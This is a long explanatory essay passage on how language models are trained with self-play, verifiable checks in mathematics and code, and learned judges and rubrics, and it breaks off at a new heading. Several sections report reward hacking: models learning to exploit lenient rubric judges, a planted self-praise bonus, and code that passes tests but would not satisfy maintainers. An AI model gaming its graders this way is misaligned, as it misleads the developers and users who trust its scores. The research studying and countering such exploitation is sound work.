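Self-play can also fail in cooperative games such as Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. The players' shared score gives exact feedback, and programs can practise as much as they like. Through practice, two copies of a program can agree that a hint about colour means "discard your oldest card", and score very well together, but a human partner would take the hint at face value. Programs that learn Hanabi through simple self-play do poorly with people for reasons like this. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, this is a wicked learning environment, so more practice with the same partner doesn't help a program play with people.

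### Self-play for language models

Most text has no winner, so researchers have had to give language models either a game or a task that a program can check. In *SPIRAL* (2025), models play text versions of zero-sum games over many turns, and the rules decide who wins, as in chess. *SPIRAL* claims that this practice improves the models' reasoning in general, not only their play.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) replaces the opponent with a proposer. One pretrained model both invents small programming tasks and tries to solve them, and running the code supplies the answers. Suppose the model writes a program that returns the second-largest number in a list. It can then practise in three ways:

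- Deduction: given the program and the list 4, 9, 7, work out that the output is 7.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 7, find a list that produces it. Any list that does so is correct.
- Induction: given several lists and their outputs, write a program that fits them.

Before using a task of the first two kinds, the system runs the program to check that it is valid and safe and gives the same output every time. If the output varied, a correct solution could fail by chance.

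A proposer does not automatically make a good opponent, however. If it earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it would learn to set impossible tasks, and the solver would learn nothing. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual remedy. The solver attempts each task k times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer earns

1 − s, provided that s is above 0 and below 1

If the solver gets eight attempts, a task it completes once is worth 0.875 and one it completes seven times is worth 0.125. This keeps tasks within reach, but it also rewards difficult tasks that may teach nothing useful, such as multiplying long numbers by hand. *CompassPlay* instead rewards the proposer according to how its tasks change the solver. Its checks come from running Python code or from Lean 4, a program that verifies formal proofs.

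*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar pair of roles for optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. The proposer writes a problem along with its mathematical formulation and code, and established solving software computes the best achievable value. The system keeps only the problems that are valid and useful for further training.

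AlphaZero learned each game separately, with different networks for chess, shogi and Go. Researchers who apply self-play to language models hope that skills will spread beyond the training tasks, but the gains they report are mostly on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which also have exact answers. It is also hard to credit self-play with the whole gain, because practice may partly bring out abilities the model already had. The model in *Absolute Zero* trains without an outside collection of problems, but it had already learned from a vast amount of human text. It can also practise only on problems whose answers a Python program can check.

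### Work without a rule for winning

Tesauro saw in 1995 that the method would be harder to use outside games. A robot needs a model of how its motors move it through the world, which is much harder to write than the rules of backgammon. A trading program may have only a fixed amount of price history to learn from, whereas a backgammon program can keep generating new games.

Most office work could easily be turned into a contest between evenly matched copies of a model, but the contest would have no built-in way to decide the winner. If two copies wrote rival business plans, nothing in the plans would determine which was better. Customers could settle it over several years. A person or another model could judge the plans immediately, but then both copies would be trained to please the judge, which creates many opportunities for reward hacking. Haggling over a price has a score, but two copies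 that bargain only with each other may develop habits that fail with human buyers, just as DORA's did with human-like players. Work that depends on people therefore needs data about how people behave as well as a way to score the result.

Outside games, formal mathematics is the field most like a board game. A proof checker identifies valid proofs as reliably as the rules of chess identify checkmate, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses one in a training loop much like AlphaZero's.

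## Why have mathematics and code moved so fast?

Computers can check much of the work in mathematics and programming. Researchers rely on answer keys, software tests and proof checkers, none of which checks everything.

### What each kind of check certifies

An answer key can check a final answer but not the reasoning behind it. Every answer in the AIME contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model can earn full reward by spotting a pattern in a few small cases and guessing that it continues. A key can't be used to grade a request such as "prove that there are infinitely many primes", because the argument itself has to be checked.

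Software tests show that a program gives the expected output on the inputs somebody chose. They don't cover other inputs or any quality that nobody wrote a test for. Suppose a program finds the median of a list by trying every ordering of the numbers until it reaches a sorted one. Five numbers have 120 orderings, so the program passes a test on them immediately. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, which could take 77 years to try at a billion a second.

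A proof checker verifies a whole argument. The most widely used one is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, explains that a formal proof reduces an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, then find a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. Lean can confirm that k = m + n works, but not k = m × n. The finished proof covers every pair of even numbers, whereas tests could cover only some of them.

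Lean cannot check that the formal statement means what its author intended. The ternary Goldbach conjecture is that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, as with 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. If someone translating it into Lean wrote "some odd number" instead of "every odd number", Lean would accept that one sum as a complete proof, even though it doesn't prove the conjecture.

Similar mistakes happen in practice. The website Left to Solve invites people to use their AI agents on 45,232 open problems and checks the results by machine. News reports in early December 2026 credited it with 2,616 solutions. According to Number 10's blog post *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (2026), thousands of the accepted proofs still need further judgement, and many have already turned out to answer the wrong question.

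### AlphaProof: practising on millions of statements

When answers can be checked with little compute, developers can use the check to train a model on many problems or to search for the best answer to one. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses the check for training, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes its main ideas.

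1. A language model based on Google's Gemini translates about a million ordinary problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean. Because it can translate one problem in many ways, this yields about 80 million formal statements.
2. A second model looks at what remains to be proved and proposes next steps. Lean carries out each valid step and returns whatever is left to prove. A search explores many sequences of steps, much as AlphaZero explores moves.
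3. When a sequence completes a proof, training makes the model more likely to choose those steps again.
4. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and practises on those, in the same way, until it can prove the original. DeepMind calls this test-time reinforcement learning.

The translations don't have to be accurate for training to work, because the model can still learn from a correct proof of a garbled statement. DeepMind could therefore use tens of millions of translations that no person had read. Accuracy matters only for the problems people want solved, and at the olympiad people translated the questions by hand.

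The variants serve the same purpose as the easier problems that developers give other models first. Some are special cases or weaker versions of the original problem, and the model can prove a few of those early on.

Other systems soon went further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

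### AlphaEvolve: searching for one good answer

AlphaEvolve, the Google system that Wei presents as the best public example of his law, doesn't train a model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the system's method to natural selection among computer programs. To fit eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, AlphaEvolve would work roughly as follows.

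1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. The starting program might lay the hexagons out in rows. The evaluator checks that none of them overlap and measures the side of the hexagon that encloses them.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and gives them to a language model, which writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores every new version.
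4. The best working versions join the collection, and the cycle starts again.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that AlphaEvolve keeps the collection varied, for instance in program length. Otherwise every program might soon be a slight variation on the same idea.

The language model's weights never change, so the process finds a better arrangement of hexagons without making the model better at geometry. The process depends on a graded score. An enclosing shape with a side of 3.94 beats one with a side of 3.95, so even a tiny gain shows which programs to build on. Checking a proof gives much less guidance, because an argument with one gap fails just as a hopeless one does.

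The evaluator verifies that an arrangement is valid, but not that it is the best possible. It also has to be strict, because if it ignored overlaps smaller than a thousandth of a unit, the search would probably find arrangements full of them.

The evaluator may matter more than the particular language model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

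### The mathematics of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems, of which OpenAI listed 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

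OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced something worth publishing on fewer than one in ten. Human referees would struggle to review work that was wrong so often. The low success rate is tolerable only if people can separate the successes from the failures with little effort, which formal proofs allow them to do.

Results on other famous problems followed within two months.

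- **Local smoothing.** Christopher Sogge's 1991 conjecture says, roughly, that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. In a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, writes that OpenAI's model produced a proof on October 18 and that OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. The result covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, which people had proved in three dimensions only in 2025.
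- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This conjecture of 1859 concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. In November, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof found with Claude. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that by November 21 more than 175,000 modules of the formal version had passed their checks, which included two independent verifiers, and that further tests were still to come.
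- **VP and VNP.** The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For large matrices there are short ways to compute the determinant. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that there are none for the permanent, which separates two classes of problems called VP and VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs come with Lean versions.
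- **The invariant subspace problem.** If one rotates ordinary space about an axis, every point on the axis stays on it. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. On December 2, Anthropic published a counterexample that Claude had found, with a Lean proof.

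The last case shows that people still need to check what a formal proof states. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three checking programs. The auditors also searched for the word "sorry", which Lean's users write in place of a missing step, and found none. Then they read the formal statement to make sure that it concerned Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians have had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces for decades, so a correct proof about a Banach space that was not a Hilbert space would not have answered the question.

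Checking a statement is a much smaller job than refereeing its proof, because the statement is usually far shorter. Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture in 2013. After corrections it ran to more than 500 pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that a formal check was finished only in November 2026.

Formal checks are arriving much faster because AI can now translate mathematics into formal code, which researchers call autoformalisation. Meta's formal versions of 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, were full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code that experts judged sound. By November they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which no one person had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors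 in 47 published papers.

But formal checking doesn't explain all of this progress. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's October results, and Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. For most of the results, the model wrote its argument in ordinary mathematical language. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. A model that is right this often without Lean has learned a good deal that no proof checker confirmed. The training may have used graders that assess ordinary proofs, or the skill may have carried over from problems with exact answers.

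### A checkable problem that moved more slowly

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have a limit, so they look for curves with higher ranks. Given a curve and 32 proposed solutions, a computer can quickly confirm that the solutions fit the equation and are independent, which proves that the rank is at least 32.

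Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun did not reach 29 until 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes AI-assisted searches that raised the record to 32 between August and November 2026. Progress was faster than before, but modest compared with the conjectures settled in the same months. The searches also used a technique that Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier.

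A likely reason is that checking identifies successes but doesn't make them more common. Mathematicians expect nearly all elliptic curves to have rank 0 or 1, so random guessing almost never produces a curve worth checking. AlphaEvolve can improve a packing of hexagons by small steps, but a slight change to a curve of rank 31 usually destroys its high rank. Besides easy verification, a system therefore needs a way to get closer to the answer, such as a graded score, easier versions of the problem or a new idea.

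### Code that passes its tests

In programming, the best-known measure of progress was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model received one report or request and the project's code, and had to change the code without seeing the tests. It succeeded if tests that had failed before the change now passed and nothing else broke.

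In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that many of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's audit of hard tasks, which Rajan also cites, found tests that required details missing from the bug report. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gave the function another name failed. The flawed tasks the audit found made up about 16% of the benchmark, so 80.9% was already close to the best score a model could be expected to get without knowing the answers in advance.

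Every leading model that OpenAI tested could recall at least some of the original problems or solutions, because the projects are public and were probably in its training text. For one task, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact human repair when given a fragment of the task's description.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on it then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

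Better tests would still miss much of what makes code useful. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts and judged none ready to use. Even the four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair one of those four, compared with 1.3 hours to do the average task from scratch.

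In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. Maintainers are the developers who decide what goes into a project. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the AI results by that figure to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

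This doesn't show that the models were incapable of better work, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would have received comments and tried again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Grading code on whether a maintainer would accept it

The coding company Cognition has tried to measure the missing part with its FrontierCode benchmark. Open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, and each spent more than 40 hours per task specifying what they would accept. A solution that breaks any essential requirement scores zero.

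*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that ordinary tests would miss. Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to write a helper function that prints warnings, and to use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, it used the helper for the first line and sent the rest directly to the same output. The result looks the same for now, but if somebody later changes where the helper sends its output, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place.

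Some of these standards can be checked by machine. FrontierCode checks whether a model has written a meaningful test by running that test on the original, faulty code, where it should fail. Other rules limit which files a model may change. A language model scores the code's style.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced version 2.0 on October 27, with larger tasks and 43% more essential requirements. Many of these cover things the instructions imply but don't state, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs and not only where the user noticed it. Scores fell for every model in the comparison, though by very different amounts.

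| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best score in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Cognition's model SWE-2 allows a more direct look at what reinforcement learning adds. According to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition started with Kimi K3, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning on coding, and gave it more. This added 5.8 points on version 1.1 of the benchmark and 6.2 points on the stricter version 2.0. If the extra training had taught the model only to satisfy narrow tests, the gain should have been smaller on version 2.0, which has more unstated requirements.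 However, Cognition makes both the model and the benchmark, and may have trained the model towards the benchmark's standards.

### Do the parts without a check lag behind?

In code, models pass tests far more often than they satisfy maintainers. It is less clear whether their ability to satisfy maintainers is also improving more slowly. In METR's 2026 study, the share of changes that maintainers would accept grew by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. That estimate is consistent with either a widening or a closing gap.

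There is less evidence about mathematics, because people still make most of the choices that a proof checker can't judge. OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 problems, so its results show little about whether the model could have found questions worth asking. With AlphaEvolve, the evaluator does all the scoring, but people still have to decide what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of specialists using the system, found that they spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and working out which scores led to valid solutions.

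The design of large software systems is even harder to measure. FrontierCode grades one change at a time, and Cognition reports that models still struggle to anticipate the long-term consequences of what they write. A maintainer who rejects the warning function is predicting that it will cause trouble in a later change. A system's design is really tested when other people have to alter it, perhaps years later. By then so much else has changed that it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the original decision.

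## Can learned judges and rubrics stand in for a missing checker?

No program can reliably check medical advice or a legal memo, so developers who want to train a model on such work usually have another model score it. This learned judge takes seconds even when the real result would take years, so training can run for as many rounds as it would with a test suite. How much this training helps depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the result people care about.

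### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chatbots, starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts which answer a person would choose:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

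Here a and b are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. People have to compare a large number of pairs to train the reward model, but after that it can score millions of new answers without more human comparisons.

The reward model learns whatever features went along with people's choices, including ones they would not defend. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and the biases of individual raters among the features that such models reward by accident. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when training optimizes hard for a score like this. According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), they found that the true quality of the answers rose, peaked and then fell.

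### Scoring against a checklist

A rubric makes the standard explicit. It is a list of criteria with weights, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights, so meeting one lowers the reward. An answer that meets only these criteria would score below 0, but some software, such as the system in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), raises such scores to 0.

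One question in *Rubrics as Rewards* is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. Suppose answer A quotes the patient's weight and blood values correctly, does the calculation, and recommends all 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but doesn't show a calculation.

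| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula correctly | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps leading to 780, then notes the lower, safer dose | 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | Met | Not met |
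| Mentions that the deficit means severe acidosis and calls for caution | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | Met | Not met |

The positive weights add up to 22. Answer A earns 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, for a reward of 0.32, and answer B, the safer one, earns 9, for 0.41. If the judge sees the steps in A, misses that the second half of the fourth criterion is absent, and gives A full credit for it, A rises to 10 out of 22, or 0.45, and training would make the model more likely to give the answer with the overdose.

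### What rubric training has achieved

The main test of medical answers is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 simulated conversations and 48,562 criteria. GPT-4.1 grades the answers against these criteria, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

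Gunjal and colleagues were among the first to use rubrics as training rewards. They took about 20,000 medical questions and as many scientific ones, and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each from a reference answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and GRPO adjusted the small model's weights. They compared this with training on a judge's rating of each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The second gain is smaller but more persuasive, because multiple-choice questions have right answers and can be scored without a judge.

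In a further experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other conversations from it.

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
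| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points to the plain rating, and giving it both added 12. Rubrics therefore help, but they work best when they draw on expert knowledge. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise.

Scores on HealthBench have risen quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0 for GPT-4o, 41.8 for o1 and 59.8 for o3. In tests with models from September 2024, physicians could improve a model's answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were scoring higher than the physicians. OpenAI then built a harder version, HealthBench Professional, from conversations that doctors wrote. In about a third of them the doctors were deliberately looking for weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians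 outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* and Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* give these scores:

| Who answered | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
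| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI made both the test and the top-scoring model. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes HealthBench and HealthBench Professional as the company's measures of progress in health, so any gap between the rubrics and good medicine also affects what the company tries to improve.

### A judge for proofs in ordinary language

The most impressive results from learned judges are in mathematics. Proofs can't be graded with an answer key, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. So the researchers trained a judge to grade proofs written in ordinary language, without a formal checker such as Lean.

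They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The judge, which DeepSeek calls the verifier, learned to write a review and then a grade. Its reward was

1 − |its grade − the mathematician's grade|

A judge could still earn full reward if it gave a bad proof the correct grade of 0 but pointed to a flaw that wasn't there. DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the flaws a judge reported were real, and multiplied the judge's reward by that model's score. The average quality score that model gave the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before.

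The prover then trained against this judge. It had to write a proof, followed by a review of its own work, and it earned

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × quality of the self-review

A flawed proof that the prover presents as perfect earns 0. The same proof with an honest account of its flaws earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate review earns 1. The best strategy is to find and repair as many flaws as possible before finishing.

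As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the judge needed new training examples. DeepSeek had the judge review each new proof many times, then checked whether the flaws it reported were real, which is easier than finding them. A proof got a low grade if enough reviews agreed on a real flaw, and a 1 if no review found one. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely.

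For the hardest contest problems, the system kept 64 candidate proofs and reviewed each one 64 times, revising the best for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed every review. If one review has a 10% chance of catching a subtle flaw, 64 independent reviews will all miss it about once in 850 cases. But repeated review doesn't help with mistakes the judge can never detect.

Human experts graded the final proofs from DeepSeek's model. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal standard, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had announced gold-medal results at the same olympiad in July 2025, also with proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek's account shows one way a model can learn to write sound proofs without a formal checker, an ability that most of OpenAI's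 October 2026 results required.

Proofs suit a learned judge unusually well. A proof contains everything needed to decide whether it is correct, and mathematicians nearly always agree about a flaw once somebody points it out.

### A judge that is too generous

In medicine and science, training against a judge has gone wrong as earlier work on reward models would predict. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a panel of three leading models that took no part in training. On medical answers written before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

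Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving.

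The weak judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of criteria on the answers written before training. In 36% of these mistakes, it gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

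Developers have a reason to use weaker, cheaper judges, because a judge has to score every attempt. Yang and colleagues report that their stronger judge costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its progress with the stronger one. The model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% on a hard version of HealthBench at about step 240 and then declined, while its score from the weaker judge kept rising, to 72%.

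A short trial run may not reveal that a model will exploit a judge's biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge by adding a bonus to answers with a certain feature. In an instruction-following task, the model began to exploit a bonus for particular words at about step 116, but began to exploit a bonus for self-praise only at about step 478. Good answers used the favoured words at least as often as bad ones, so ordinary training made those words more common. Self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, did more damage despite spreading later. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with a clean judge, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

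### A rubric that leaves things out

A better judge doesn't solve the problem if it is applying an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel of leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them.

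On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The researchers think the rubrics' emphasis probably explains this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% to errors and other faults it should avoid. Rubric writers can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could be wrong or long-winded. During training, the model learned to include more of what the rubrics rewarded but got slightly worse at avoiding faults. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

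This evidence is limited because the panel members are models too, and without a rubric they may simply prefer shorter answers. The researchers also trained each version only once and didn't test whether rewriting the rubrics would remove the effect. But HealthBench's own rubrics are also lopsided, with 76% of their weight on things to include, and judges with and without rubrics disagreed there too. A rising HealthBench score could hide a loss of accuracy or relevance. The weight on inclusion could also account for some of the models' lead over physicians, who may write shorter answers than the rubrics favour.

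### What helps

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it stopped wrong credit from growing and cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a more accurate judge does not always train a better model. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that scored it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0-to-10 scores were less accurate but produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, because they gave fewer ties and GRPO learns nothing from answers that tie.

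Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria before scoring each group of answers, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns marks every time. All the answers in a group are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison fair. Late in training, this raised the average marks given by the strong judge by as much as 3 points on the medical test and 7 on a scientific one. A rubric may also repeat one requirement in several criteria. When half the criteria are removed at random, three near-copies all disappear only one time in eight, so a variant of the method groups near-copies and drops them together.

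Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Qwen3-8B's score on the scientific test fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The peak medical scores were almost the same, at 31.2% and 31.5%. A developer who knew when to stop training could have got most of the benefit without dropout.

The training judge's scores can't show when to stop training, because they keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model itself. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how probable those answers were when the model couldn't see the rubric. In useful training, the two probabilities move closer together, because the model starts to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through training. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps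 of the panel's highest score, and finding that point required no outside judge. This method detects when the model has learned to fool the judge. It is less likely to detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures how far the model has absorbed the rubric, including its faults.

Better rubrics address that problem more directly. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that a poor rubric can be worse than none. On a set of difficult pairs of answers, GPT-4o picked the better one 55.6% of the time without a rubric and only 42.9% with one that a model had written from the question alone. Their method starts with eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet, because it does little to identify the best one. It also removes duplicates and criteria that favour a weaker model's answers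 over a stronger model's. With the refined rubrics, accuracy rose to 73.3%. Models trained with them also improved on the hard version of HealthBench.

A bad criterion can be hard to recognise by reading it. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics and asked a model which version was better. The model chose correctly 40% of the time when it read the rubrics, and 91% when it compared answers written to satisfy each one. The method also tests whether a criterion is needed by editing a strong answer that ignores it to comply, then checking whether the answer improves. Developers can repeat these tests to improve a rubric step by step, but they must generate and compare many more answers.

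Another approach uses a judge only for what a program can't check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on questions about images. Where a criterion had an exact answer, such as a time or a number, one model copied the value from the response and a program compared it with the key. The copying model never saw the key, so it couldn't substitute the correct value for the one in the response. A judge scored the remaining criteria, and a response that failed an essential criterion received no reward. The average score over 15 tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than after training with exact checks of the final answer alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, also describes a study in which combining exact checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

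### Can a model learn to be better than its experts?

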